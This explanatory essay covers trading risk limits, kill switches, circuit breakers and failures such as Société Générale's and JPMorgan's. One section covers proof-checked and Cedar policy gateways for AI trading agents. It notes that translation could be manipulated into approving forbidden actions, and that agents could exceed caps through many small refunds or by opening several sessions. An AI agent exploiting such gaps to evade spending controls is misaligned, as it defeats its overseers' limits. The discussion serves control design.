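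Even when all these assumptions hold, the proof does not show that the limit is sensible, because it would hold equally well if the limit were 150 million tonnes instead of 150. It would also hold for a program that refused every order, so a firm should separately require the check to accept any order within the limit.

### Limits that a price move can breach

The trader's position changes only when she trades, but a price rise can take its notional value over a limit without any order, as with the $95 million shareholding that passed a $100 million cap. An invariant must hold after every possible step, including price changes, which never pass through the check. A VaR limit can be breached in the same way when volatility rises, as can a loss limit when the market moves against her.

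The firm can still prove a weaker property. If R is the measured risk of her holdings, the check can accept an order only if, at current prices,

R after the order ≤ the larger of L and R before the order

If a trader is within her limit, an accepted order leaves her within it. If a price move has already taken her over, an accepted order cannot increase the breach at the prices used in the check. For example, after a price rise takes her over a notional limit, she can sell some of her shares but cannot buy more. A simpler rule that refused all orders during a breach would stop her from reducing the position.

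Open orders make even this property harder to guarantee. For a position limit, the worst cases are that all the buy orders trade and none of the sell orders do, or the reverse. For a VaR limit, one purchase may offset the risk of another, so the worst case may be that some other combination of orders trades. With 20 open orders there are about a million combinations, even if each order trades completely or not at all. Prices may also change before an order trades, so a purchase that would have reduced risk when it passed the check may increase risk when it trades.

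The weaker property, that no order increases a breach, is almost useless for a loss limit. An order that doubles the trader's position does not change the loss she has already made, so it does not increase the breach. The firm would need a further rule that she may only reduce her positions once she reaches the limit, and she could still lose more while reducing them.

To guarantee more than this, the firm has to assume something about prices. If the price cannot rise by more than 10% before she has time to sell, a cap of $90.9 million at the time of purchase keeps her within $100 million. The proof is only as reliable as the 10% figure, just as proofs about guaranteed-safe AI depend on the accuracy of the world model.

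### Proofs about what AI agents may do

AI systems have greatly reduced the specialist labour needed to produce proofs. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) reports that one such system, Aristotle, built by the company Harmonic, produced computer-checked solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The harder part now is writing a specification that matches what the firm intends.

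Rashie proposes using Aristotle to control AI agents that trade. In this design, called the Lean-Agent Protocol, compliance staff write rules in English and Aristotle translates them into Lean, a programming language and proof checker similar to Coq. When an agent proposes a trade, software turns the proposal into a mathematical claim that the trade obeys the rules. The trade goes ahead only if Lean verifies the claim.

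One of Rashie's sample rules forbids trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital. If the firm has $10 million, this could mean that no single trade may exceed $1 million, in which case ten trades could use up all the capital. It could also mean that the day's trades together may not exceed $1 million. Lean would accept a translation of either reading, because neither contains a logical error. Aristotle can use Lean's error messages to repair faulty code, but it could not use them to determine which reading the staff meant.

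Rashie recognises that translation is the main weakness. An attacker might lead Aristotle to translate a forbidden action as a permitted one, and Lean would then approve it. To defend against this, Rashie proposes a fixed table linking financial terms to Lean symbols and a trial period in which staff compare the system's verdicts with their own. Rashie gives a plan for the trial but no results.

The preprint also argues that a filter built on a language model would fail the market access rule because it could not guarantee the broker "exclusive control". But according to the SEC's staff, that requirement concerns who may adjust the checks, not whether the checks ever make mistakes.

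Rashie's estimate that each check by the Lean-Agent Protocol would take about 5 microseconds comes from Cedar, a language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed for rules about who may do what in a computer system. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model of Cedar written in Lean takes a median of 6 microseconds to decide one request, but this does not include checking a proof. Checking all the proofs about Cedar and compiling the models takes about three minutes, though a proof about a single trade could be far shorter. How quickly the Lean-Agent Protocol could approve a trade is therefore still unknown.

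Proving something about each trade may be unnecessary. An ordinary program can compare a trade with a $1 million limit, and proving once that the program always makes this comparison correctly is more useful. Disselkoen and colleagues did something similar for Cedar. They proved that their Lean model allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it, and that the order of the rules doesn't affect the decision.

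The software that AWS runs is a separate program written in Rust. The team considered running code generated from Lean, but thought it would be hard to debug, and found the tools for verifying Rust code too limited. Instead, they test the Rust program against the Lean model on millions of random inputs. Writing the proofs exposed four bugs, and testing exposed another 21. The evidence that the Rust program is correct therefore comes from very thorough testing, whereas Garg and Sarswat's checker runs code extracted from the verified algorithm.

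Cedar's designers also kept the language simple enough for software to analyze a whole set of rules. *Cedar* (2024) explains that a developer who rewrites the rules can confirm that the new ones allow exactly the same requests as the old ones.

AWS now uses Cedar to restrict AI agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that tests each request an agent makes to a tool, such as a payment system, before letting it through. Like the position check, the gateway can't stop requests that bypass it. Staff can write rules in English, which software translates into Cedar, and AWS uses automated reasoning to flag rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. *AutoCedar* (2026) also uses a verifier to guide AI agents as they write Cedar rules. Such checks can catch a rule that permits everything, but they cannot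 show whether the author meant 10% per trade or per day unless someone specifies that too.

Even a correctly translated rule may not limit the total an agent pays out. Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives an example rule that lets an agent issue a refund if the amount is below 200. An agent could obey this rule and still issue 100 refunds of 199, for a total of 19,900. Cedar cannot add up the refunds by itself, because it returns the same decision for the same request regardless of what happened before. InfoQ (2026) notes that this makes its decisions easier to audit and analyse.

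In 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that lets rules depend on what an agent has already done. A rule can therefore set a cumulative cap, but AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that it can use only the history of one "policy session". If a firm caps refunds at 1,000 per session, an agent that can open ten sessions can pay out 10,000 without breaking the rule.

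## Kill switches and trading halts

A verified check enforces only the property someone specified. When a program goes wrong in some other way, the firm needs to be able to stop it. Knight Capital had no procedure for disconnecting its router. The European Commission's RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm with several trading systems may use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw all the orders or any chosen part of them. To withdraw only some orders, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client sent each one, which RTS 6 also requires. Without this information, staff would have to stop everything to stop one suspect program.

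### What sets off the switch

A trader or risk manager can decide to use a kill switch, but a firm or exchange can also set a control to act by itself. Common triggers are:

- Exposure: in 2014 Nasdaq introduced an optional switch that cancels a firm's open orders and disables its connections once the value of its executed orders passes a level the firm has chosen, according to the Federal Register (2014).
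- Losses: a firm or its broker sets a daily loss limit for an account. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) recommends alerts before the limit, so that the two can discuss what to do.
- Repetition: the RTS 6 throttle acts after a set number of repeated executions.
- Message rate: an exchange rejects messages from a firm that sends too many per second. FIA adds that it should never reject a cancellation for this reason, which would trap a faulty program's orders in the market.
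- A lost connection: the exchange tries to cancel every order sent through a connection that has failed.

A loss limit can trigger later than an exposure limit when a program malfunctions. Suppose a faulty program buys 2,000 tonnes of coffee at $5,000 a tonne. It holds $10 million of coffee but has lost almost nothing, so a daily loss limit of $100,000 does not trigger. If the price then drops by 5% before anyone can trade, the loss jumps to $500,000. A loss limit is more useful against a strategy that loses money gradually while its positions stay within their limits.

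*Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC* lets a firm cap the total value of its purchases and sales in a day, including unexecuted orders. The firm decides in advance whether a breach will only trigger a notification, block new orders, or block new orders and cancel most open ones. Because the cap adds purchases and sales together, it would catch a program like Knight's. But a market maker that buys and sells $1 million of shares ten times uses up $20 million of the cap and ends with no position, so it has to set the cap well above the value of its ordinary daily trading.

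### Who may stop trading and who may restart it

FIA recommends that both the trader and the person responsible for risk be able to use a firm's own kill switch. If a broker cuts off a customer, the customer should not be able to override the decision. The European Commission's RTS 6 requires that compliance staff either have direct access to the switch or be able at all times to reach someone who does.

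Trading venues have kill switches too. The FCA's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions* requires a venue to be able to suspend a member on its own initiative or at the request of the member, the firm that clears the member's trades, the regulator, or the clearing house, if its rules allow. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), known as RTS 7, lists three cases in which the venue must be able to cancel a member's orders: the member asks because it cannot delete them, the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or the venue or regulator has ordered a suspension.

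Access to a kill switch can be contentious when one firm trades under another's name. In March 2025 the New York Stock Exchange stopped its floor brokers from setting kill switch actions for orders they entered under another member's identifier, so only that member could set them, according to PolicyRisk's *NYSE Speeds Up Brokers' Safety Nets on the Floor* (2025). The exchange let the brokers set them again a year later, according to PolicyRisk's *NYSE Brokers Get Risk Remote Control Upgrade* (2026).

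Exchanges often make restarting harder than stopping. After an automatic block, NYSE restores a firm's access only with the firm's consent and, if the firm has arranged it, the consent of its clearing firm. The Federal Register (2019) describes a stricter rule at one of Nasdaq's options exchanges, where a firm that had used the kill switch had to ask the exchange verbally before staff would restore its access. A phone call takes little effort and gives exchange staff a chance to ask whether the firm has found the fault.

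A kill switch also has to work when the trading system fails. A week after Knight's loss, Flanagan (2012), in *Taming Runaway Algos in the Wake of Knight*, quoted Michael Chin, the head of a company that sold hardware kill switches, who argued that monitoring must be separate from the trading system so that one failure doesn't disable both. Chin had a commercial interest in this view, but FIA gives similar advice. It recommends that exchanges offer a separate channel for viewing and cancelling orders, and warns that a major network failure at the trading firm could disable this channel too. Only the exchange's automatic cancellation would then remain.

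### Stopping halfway through a hedge

Cancelling orders does not undo trades already made. Suppose the coffee firm's program has to buy 300 tonnes for December and sell 300 tonnes for March as a hedge. It has bought all 300 tonnes and sold 120 when someone uses the kill switch, which cancels the order to sell the other 180. The firm is now 180 tonnes long. If both prices fall by $200 a tonne, it loses $60,000 on December and makes only $24,000 on March, a net loss of $36,000. It would have had no net loss if the program had finished or had never started.

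The table compares the firm's choices, assuming that trading in a hurry costs it $30 a tonne.

| What the firm does next | Tonnes traded | Cost of trading | Loss if both prices then fall by $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $0 | $36,000 |
| Completes the hedge | 180 | $5,400 | $0 |
| Closes both positions | 420 | $12,600 | $0 |

Completing the hedge is the cheapest way to remove the risk, but the switch may prevent it. NYSE's block accepts only cancellations. FIA notes that a kill switch may instead allow orders that reduce risk, but then someone has to define risk. Selling 180 tonnes for March cuts the net position from 180 tonnes to zero but raises the gross position from 420 to 600. A switch that allowed only reductions in the gross position would block this sale but let the firm buy back the 120 tonnes it had sold, leaving it 300 tonnes long with no hedge.

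A lost connection can do the same damage if the exchange then cancels the unfinished sale. FIA therefore wants cancellation on disconnection to be optional, so that each firm can judge whether cancelling would raise or lower its risk.

Automatically closing a large position can be worse than leaving it open. Suppose every 100 tonnes of coffee sold lowers the price by $10 a tonne. A program that sells 3,000 tonnes at once lowers the price by $300 and receives on average $150 a tonne less than the starting price, which costs the firm $450,000. Other firms that hold coffee lose $300 a tonne on paper, and some may reach their own loss limits and start selling too. Selling slowly avoids some of this but keeps the firm exposed for longer, as happened to Credit Suisse after Archegos defaulted.

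RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and to have another way to manage its orders and positions afterwards. The firm must test these arrangements every year.

### Slow people and nervous machines

RTS 6 requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. At Knight's average pace, the firm's gross position would have grown by about $12 million in that time. People then need to read and understand the alert, and they may not want to act on it, because a needless stop is embarrassing and has an immediate cost, while the cost of waiting is uncertain.

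Suppose a needless stop costs a firm $50,000, and leaving a real malfunction running for another ten minutes costs $10 million. If p is the probability that the malfunction is real, the firm should stop when

p × $10 million > (1 − p) × $50,000

or when p is above about 0.5%. Staff should therefore stop the program even if they are 99% sure that nothing is wrong. A trader who expects blame for a needless stop will probably wait for much stronger evidence.

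FIA's advice may encourage firms to delay using a kill switch. FIA describes the switch as a last resort, for when other measures have failed or aren't feasible, and suggests that good pre-trade checks might make it redundant. That is reasonable for a broker deciding whether to cut off a whole customer, but less convincing for a switch that stops one program, where a mistake would do far less harm. FIA itself encourages firms to build switches that can target individual systems.

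An automatic trigger avoids the delay of waiting for a person to decide, but it cannot distinguish a malfunction from an unusual day. *Breaking news* (Winkelmann and Yao, 2026) examines automatic trading halts that begin immediately after the release of economic data, when prices have a good reason to move. A trigger that needlessly stopped the program on each of 250 trading days would cost $12.5 million a year, more than the malfunction it was meant to prevent. A firm could reasonably let software stop a single program but have a person decide whether to stop the whole firm's trading, provided that the firm's hard limits still apply while that person decides.

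### Halting the whole market

A firm's kill switch stops one trader, whereas a market-wide halt, or circuit breaker, stops everyone at once, including traders with half-finished hedges. The United States introduced circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost more than 20% in a day. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20% (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*).

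Supporters of trading halts argue that panicking investors need time to gather information. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare a bank run to a falling market in which prices spiral downward because investors fail to coordinate. A pause in trading might stop the spiral.

It might also start one, if investors hurry to sell before the market closes. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled a market with two investors who disagree about a stock's future dividend. The more optimistic one borrows to buy extra shares. Trading stops for good if the price falls below (1 − α)S₀, where S₀ is the opening price and α is the permitted fall, such as 7%. The effect works as follows:

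1. After the market closes, the optimist cannot sell if the news gets worse, so he might be unable to repay a loan. He therefore has to be free of debt by the time it closes.
2. To pay off his debt he must sell shares to the pessimist, and the price has to drop until the pessimist is willing to hold them.
3. The optimist can see this coming and starts to sell as the price nears the threshold, which pushes it closer.

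Suppose the optimist has 90% of the wealth and values a share at $100, while the pessimist values it at $90. With no circuit breaker, the price is roughly the average weighted by wealth, or $99. When a circuit breaker closes the market, the price is $90, because only the pessimist's valuation counts. If each had half the wealth, the price would start at about $95 and fall by only about $5. The price can therefore fall further when pessimists hold a small share of the wealth.

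Market participants call this the magnet effect. Because of it, anyone who sets the threshold using price records from before the circuit breaker existed will underestimate how often it will trigger. In the model, a halt lasts until the final date, so the effect is presumably weaker for a 15-minute pause.

Data on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 give the prediction some support. As the market approached the threshold, trading volume rose, large downward moves became more likely, and volatility rose at an increasing rate. Falling markets tend to be volatile anyway, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a comparison with an identical market that had no circuit breaker, which only the model can provide. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the published version, concludes that halts can make investors better off on the whole if much of the trading they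 prevent is irrational speculation, and worse off if investors mostly trade to share risk.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016, after a turbulent year for its stock market. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies.

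On January 4, the first trading day, the index reached both thresholds. Chen, Petukhov and Wang report that it took seven minutes after the pause to fall from the first to the second. On January 7 it took one minute, according to DW, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. That half hour included the 15-minute pause, so investors had less than 15 minutes to trade all day. The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening.

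The regulator itself blamed a "magnet effect" but denied that the circuit breaker was the main cause of the fall, according to a translation of its statement in the Danish newsletter Økonomisk Ugebrev. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) thought the thresholds were too low and too close together. After a pause at 5%, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market, so anyone who wanted to sell had reason to do it at once. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

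Two days in one market are not enough to separate the effect of halts in general from the effect of badly chosen thresholds. The first American halt, on October 27, 1997, went much the same way. Trading stopped for 30 minutes after prices fell about 4.5%. When it resumed, prices fell so fast that the market closed early, 24 minutes after reopening. The market stabilised the next day, and regulators later widened the thresholds.

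The American circuit breaker did not trip again until March 2020, when the pandemic set it off four times in ten days. Li and Yao (2023) began *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* as a study of the pandemic, and concluded that such halts helped to stabilise markets, although they made trading conditions worse at first. Hui Chen doubts that the halts were needed. He told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs of dysfunction in the data as the market neared the threshold, and suggested that regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. He also recommended wider thresholds for markets that are normally more volatile, such as China's.

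### The Bank of England and AI trading agents

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, spoke about AI agents at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on June 30, 2026. She said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but thought this could change quickly (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). She argued that existing rules did not anticipate autonomous agents, and that relying on a human in the loop for everything they do is "unlikely to be realistic".

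Breeden's main worry about trading was that many agents might respond to the same event in the same way and make a crisis worse. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of agents lead them to herd. Breeden did not propose a rule, but she said this research could also explore whether agents' objectives might include public policy goals, and whether the market needs guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches. These guardrails would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

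In January, a parliamentary committee criticised the Bank of England and the FCA for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, and in April the two agreed to take steps in response, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The FCA has since consulted on moving provisions of RTS 7, the standard that covers trading venues' kill switches, into its own rulebook. It expects to publish its final policy in the first half of 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*.

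A market-wide halt for AI agents could suffer from the magnet effect too. Agents that knew the threshold might start selling as the price approached it, and if they reasoned alike, they would sell at nearly the same moment. A switch that stopped only the faulty model's agents would leave other traders free to buy, but venues would have to know which orders came from that model. RTS 6 makes each firm keep track of which algorithm sent an order, but several firms may build their algorithms on the same model.

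## Trading losses in which limits were evaded, waived or redefined

Knight Capital lost money because its $2 million limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. Staff at Société Générale and JPMorgan regularly compared traders' positions with limits, but both banks still lost billions. At Société Générale in 2008, the figure staff checked against the limit was false. At JPMorgan in 2012, staff could see that a portfolio was far over one limit, but it stayed over for months. The bank also changed how it calculated another limit.

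### A €49 billion position under a €125 million limit

Jérôme Kerviel worked on an eight-person Société Générale desk in Paris. He mainly traded turbo warrants, which are options that expire early if a share or index crosses a set price. The desk sold these to clients and hedged by buying or selling the underlying asset. A hedged desk should have little net exposure, and the bank limited this desk's net position to €125 million.

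Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's inspectors, reconstructs Kerviel's positions. From January 2007 he made huge bets on share index futures, mostly on Germany's DAX.

| Date | Hidden position in index futures | Multiple of the desk's limit |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2007 | €5.6 billion short | 45 |
| June 30, 2007 | €28 billion short | 224 |
| October 31, 2007 | €30 billion short | 240 |
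| December 31, 2007 | None | 0 |
| January 18, 2008 | €49 billion long | 392 |

Kerviel's 2007 bets made €1.5 billion, which he also hid. The bank discovered the last position on January 20, 2008, and sold it over the next three days at a loss of €6.4 billion. Subtracting the 2007 profit leaves a net loss of €4.9 billion.

The limit did not reveal any of this because Kerviel had entered fictitious trades in the opposite direction. If R is his real position and F the fictitious one, the bank's system calculated

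Net position = R + F

With R at €49 billion and F at −€49 billion, the net position is zero. From April 2007, Kerviel's manager compared the desk's net position with its limit, and the inspectors thought he did this part of his job satisfactorily. He did not look through the list of the day's trades, and they believed that doing so would have exposed the fraud.

On the same records, the gross position would have been €98 billion. Adding a false trade can lower a net figure but can only raise a gross one. FX Markets' *Kerviel acted alone* reported that the bank admitted it had not monitored nominal (gross) positions or trades later cancelled or changed.

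A gross limit would have had to be high enough to allow real hedging, which also produces large offsetting positions. One of the desk's sidelines, trading in competitors' warrants, needed hedges totaling €916 million over the second half of 2007, and the limit would also have had to accommodate the desk's main business. But even a €5 billion limit would have been several times the sideline's total, and Kerviel's real futures alone had passed €5 billion by the end of March 2007.

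### Alerts that ended with an explanation

The inspectors found 74 occasions between June 2006 and January 2008 when control staff noticed something odd about Kerviel's trades. They linked 39 of these directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly. Staff had nearly always followed their procedures, but these rarely told them to verify a trader's explanation or inform a superior, so they usually did neither.

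In October 2007, the risk department emailed Kerviel's desk, with copies to his managers, because positions he had held overnight in three shares had put the desk €10 million over its limit. Kerviel himself replied and confirmed the breach, and his manager did not investigate. At the time, Kerviel's hidden futures position was close to €30 billion.

Limits involving Kerviel's portfolios had already been exceeded five times since July 2006. Risk staff blamed recurring problems in how the bank's computers recorded trades. They notified him and his superiors and made sure the figure returned to normal. This was a reasonable response to a data error, but it was not enough to rule out concealment, because a trader who can alter the data can also correct the figure.

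Other departments treated much larger discrepancies in the same way. In June 2007, accountants compared the bank's records with a subsidiary's and found differences of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion. They accepted the explanation that someone had entered the wrong counterparty. In November, the futures exchange Eurex asked about Kerviel's strategy and mentioned that he had bought 6,000 DAX futures in two hours. These were worth nearly €1.2 billion, almost ten times the desk's limit. The compliance department passed his explanation to his manager, who did not react.

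The desk was also growing faster than the departments that checked it. Its trading volume doubled in a year, and *Reports highlight SG weaknesses* quotes a parallel review by the accountants PwC that found a "mismatch" between the resources of the control functions and the level of trading. The desk had no manager for two and a half months in early 2007, when Kerviel began to take his largest positions. That March, he approved the results of his own main trading book.

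Barings, a British merchant bank, let Nick Leeson run both the trading and the settlement of trades at its futures business in Singapore, so he could control the records of his own losses. Those losses destroyed the bank in 1995. The usual remedy is segregation of duties, which divides a transaction so that nobody can start, approve and record it alone. Société Générale had separate departments for these tasks, but the separation was weaker in practice. The assistant who recorded Kerviel's trades belonged to an independent division and was supposed to provide the first check on him, but entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. Whether or not the assistant knew they were fictitious, someone who spends the day helping a trader will find it hard to challenge him.

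The inspectors concluded that Kerviel's superiors did not know about the fictitious trades or the size of his positions. The bank had an interest in that conclusion, and the inspectors could not question his former manager, who had left. But they did not excuse his superiors. Kerviel declared earnings of €43 million for 2007, six times the previous year's figure. He attributed €25 million of this to trading competitors' warrants, but the inspectors estimated that this trading had earned him about €3 million.

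### Records that the trader could not change

Kerviel's fictitious trades existed only in the bank's systems, but his futures were real, so the bank had to deposit collateral for them with its broker in Frankfurt. The broker's daily statement listed the deposit required for each account. From April 2007, the account Kerviel used accounted for about a quarter of the deposits the broker required from his division, and in early November its share reached 60%.

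The team that received these statements had to find enough securities to cover the total. It did not analyze the accounts one by one, and did not know that this account covered only the trading book that Kerviel used. A monthly breakdown of the cost went to a manager five levels above him, who was too senior to study it in detail. The bank therefore had a record of his trading that he could not edit, but nobody compared it with what he was supposed to be doing.

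A record of this kind eventually led to Kerviel's discovery. On January 7, 2008, credit risk staff noticed an enormous exposure to a single broker from eight fictitious trades and suspected a mistake. Kerviel cancelled the trades two days later, the exposure disappeared from the daily report, and the staff closed the matter.

Accountants working out the bank's capital requirements had copied the data on January 8, when it still included the eight trades Kerviel later cancelled. On January 15, they saw that these trades added about €3 billion to the bank's risk-weighted assets. They asked Kerviel to explain, did not understand his answers, and kept asking. He then named a different counterparty. On Saturday, January 19, the bank contacted that counterparty and learned that the trade did not exist.

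The bank therefore learned from one call to the counterparty what it had not learned from months of emails to Kerviel. A firm cannot telephone about every trade, but it can automatically compare its positions with the records of exchanges, clearing houses and counterparties, and keep copies of its own records that traders cannot alter. These checks have to cover cancelled trades as well as current ones, because the trades that matter may be cancelled before anyone looks.

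At Société Générale, a stricter version of the same limit that blocked every order taking the desk's recorded net position above €125 million would have achieved little, because the fictitious trades would have kept the recorded position below that level. At JPMorgan, by contrast, the existing records were enough for staff to see a breach.

### JPMorgan leaves one limit breached and recalculates another

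JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In 2012 it lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The positions were so large that other traders called the person behind them the London Whale. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on the losses in 2013.

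One of the limits that the CIO exceeded appears to have capped the portfolio's sensitivity to credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for lending to companies. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Subcommittee's findings, quotes Ina Drew, who ran the CIO, as writing that she had "no memory" of the limit and calling it "old and outdated". She agreed to raise it. By April 17, the portfolio was 1,074% over the limit, almost 12 times the permitted level, according to an internal email. The breach had lasted 71 days, so it had begun by early February.

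Drew was responsible for the CIO's profits as well as its risks, so she was the wrong person to decide how much more risk it could take, even if she was right that the limit was out of date. The CIO also kept adding to its positions despite the breach. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, told the Subcommittee that the credit trades added to risk instead of reducing it, according to Insider Monkey.

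The CIO also had a VaR limit. In January 2012 the bank introduced a new VaR model for the CIO, which roughly halved the reported risk. This left room for more trades under the limit, although the portfolio was no less risky than before.

For the bond dealer with four limits, such a model would have the same effect as halving volatility. Her VaR limit would allow twice as many bonds, and only her sensitivity and stress limits would restrain her. At the CIO, VaR fell while the portfolio was far over its sensitivity limit, so the sensitivity limit did not protect against the change to the VaR limit. The Subcommittee also found that the CIO had no concentration limits. Such limits might have restricted its share of a market, as NYMEX tried to restrict Amaranth's.

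The new model also had errors. JPMorgan's own review found that an overworked employee in London had copied and pasted the wrong figures into a spreadsheet, which distorted the results, according to Fortune (2013). The more serious fault was letting a limit on such a large portfolio depend on someone copying figures by hand. A critic quoted by Fortune doubted that the review was independent, and it placed much of the blame on junior employees or executives who had already left. That is reason to be cautious about how the review divided the blame, but there is less reason to doubt the spreadsheet error, because admitting it was embarrassing for the bank.

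### Changing a limit without making it meaningless

Limits sometimes have to change. A bank that wins more clients may need to hold more shares to serve them, and a limit set three years ago may no longer suit its business. If the bank cannot raise the limit, traders will probably learn to ignore it, or managers will set the next one so high that it never restricts trading, as at Merrill Lynch. A new VaR model may also be better than the old one.

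Forcing a trader back under a limit immediately can also be expensive. Société Générale's final loss was 13% of the position it sold, and selling €49 billion of futures in three days may have increased that loss. The bank could hardly have kept such a position, but a trader who is slightly over a limit after a market move may do better to reduce her position gradually.

Such breaches seem to be common. Banks rarely publish how often they exceed their internal limits, so most of the evidence comes from investigations of failures, which may overstate how common breaches are elsewhere. At Credit Suisse, the auditors' counts from October 2020 add up to 1,004 open breaches, 82% of them from market moves. Treating all of these as misconduct would have been unfair and probably impossible. But with so many open, the few that mattered, such as Archegos's, would have been easy to overlook.

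A firm can treat an exception as a temporary limit with its own amount and end date. Suppose a desk with a limit of $100 million gets permission to hold $120 million for five trading days. During those days, the system blocks any order that would take it above $120 million. On the sixth day the limit returns to $100 million, and if the desk is still above it, the system accepts only orders that reduce the position, which the desk can do gradually. If the desk wants more time, someone has to approve a new exception, and a desk that needs one every week probably has the wrong limit. Without an end date, a breach can continue because nobody acts to stop it. The CIO's breach lasted 71 days and Archegos's lasted 169.

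The person who approves an exception to a limit should not earn more if the trade does well. Usually this means a risk department that reports separately from the business. The department needs enough staff and authority to refuse. Société Générale's risk department was formally independent, yet it accepted computer error as the explanation for breaches. Credit Suisse's credit department was independent too, but its senior staff did not insist on a deadline for Archegos. Traders often know more about a position than the risk department does, so it makes sense for them to argue for an exception, as long as someone else decides whether to grant it.

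Model changes need the same separation, because halving the measured risk has much the same effect as doubling the limit. One safeguard is to calculate both figures for today's portfolio and adjust the limit in proportion:

New limit = old limit × VaR under the new model ÷ VaR under the old model

If the VaR on $100 million of the dealer's bonds falls from $1.1 million to $0.55 million, her limit falls from $1.5 million to $0.75 million, so she can still hold $134 million of them. The bank may then decide to raise her limit, but it has to do so openly. Someone who does not benefit from a lower VaR should check the new model and run it alongside the old one for a while.

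This adjustment works only for the portfolio on the day of the change. Suppose the new model halves the VaR of the dealer's bonds but cuts the VaR of a combination of long bonds and short bills by 90%. After the adjustment, she could hold five times as much of that combination as before. The bank would need to compare the two models on positions she might take later as well as those she already has.

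## Delegated spending authority

At Société Générale, the assistant who was supposed to check Kerviel's trades entered some of the fictitious ones. A purchasing office runs a similar risk if one person can order goods, confirm that they arrived and pay for them. A dishonest clerk could then pay a friend's company for machines that do not exist. Companies and governments therefore apply segregation of duties to purchases too, alongside an authority matrix.

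### One purchase from request to payment

The coffee firm's matrix might look like this:

| Role | Kind of commitment | Amount | Co-approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing clerk | Equipment and supplies | Up to $10,000 | None |
| Purchasing clerk | Equipment and supplies | $10,000 to $100,000 | Purchasing manager |
| Chief executive | Equipment and supplies | Above $100,000 | Finance director |
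| Chief executive | Loans and guarantees | Any amount | The board |

Spending limits can depend on the kind of commitment as well as the amount. If a firm guarantees a café's bank loan, it pays nothing at first but may later have to repay the whole loan. HM Treasury's *Office for Value for Money* (2025), a plan to reform British spending controls, gives a limit of £3 million on guarantees and indemnities outside the normal course of business. Several departments covered by that limit could approve more than £100 million of ordinary spending by themselves.

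Suppose the coffee firm wants to buy a roaster for $60,000.

1. Request: the head of roasting asks for the machine and names the budget that will pay for it.
2. Approval: the clerk collects quotes and picks a supplier. The price is above $10,000, so the purchasing manager has to agree.
3. Order: the clerk signs the contract. The firm now owes $60,000, so the purchasing system deducts that sum from the budget at once, just as a position check counts orders that have not traded yet.
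4. Receipt: a warehouse worker confirms that the right machine has arrived.
5. Payment: an accountant compares the order, the warehouse's record and the supplier's invoice, and pays if all three agree.

If the supplier bills $66,000, the accountant will notice that the invoice doesn't match the order. If the roaster never arrives, there will be no warehouse record. But only the manager who approves the purchase checks whether the firm has a use for a second roaster.

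Written rules that separate duties achieve little if the software lets one person do everything. The Army Corps of Engineers (2005) reported that army auditors had found this weakness in its financial system, where some employees had permission to create and approve a request, commit the money and record the arrival of the goods.

US government purchase cards skip some of these steps on purpose, because the paperwork for a small purchase can cost more than it saves. The cardholder orders and pays at the same time. According to *Card / Account Holders and Approving Officials Purchase Training*, a course from the General Services Administration, which runs the card program, an approving official must then check that the purchases are proper. This official is usually the cardholder's supervisor. Many agencies also require approval before each purchase. Where they don't, the official may first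 see a purchase on the monthly statement, after the bank has paid the seller.

### Passing authority down

Officials can delegate only authority that they have. Employees of FHWA, the US highway agency, may hold a purchase card only if they are contracting officers with a warrant or have a written delegation from the head of contracting. A warrant is a certificate stating how large a contract the officer may sign for the government. *GPC Delegations of Authority and Appointment Letters*, a military guide, gives an authority matrix for card users. Before a general increase in October 2025, an ordinary cardholder could usually spend up to $10,000 on one purchase. In an emergency operation the limit was $20,000 inside the United States and $35,000 outside it, and half as much for officials who paid by check.

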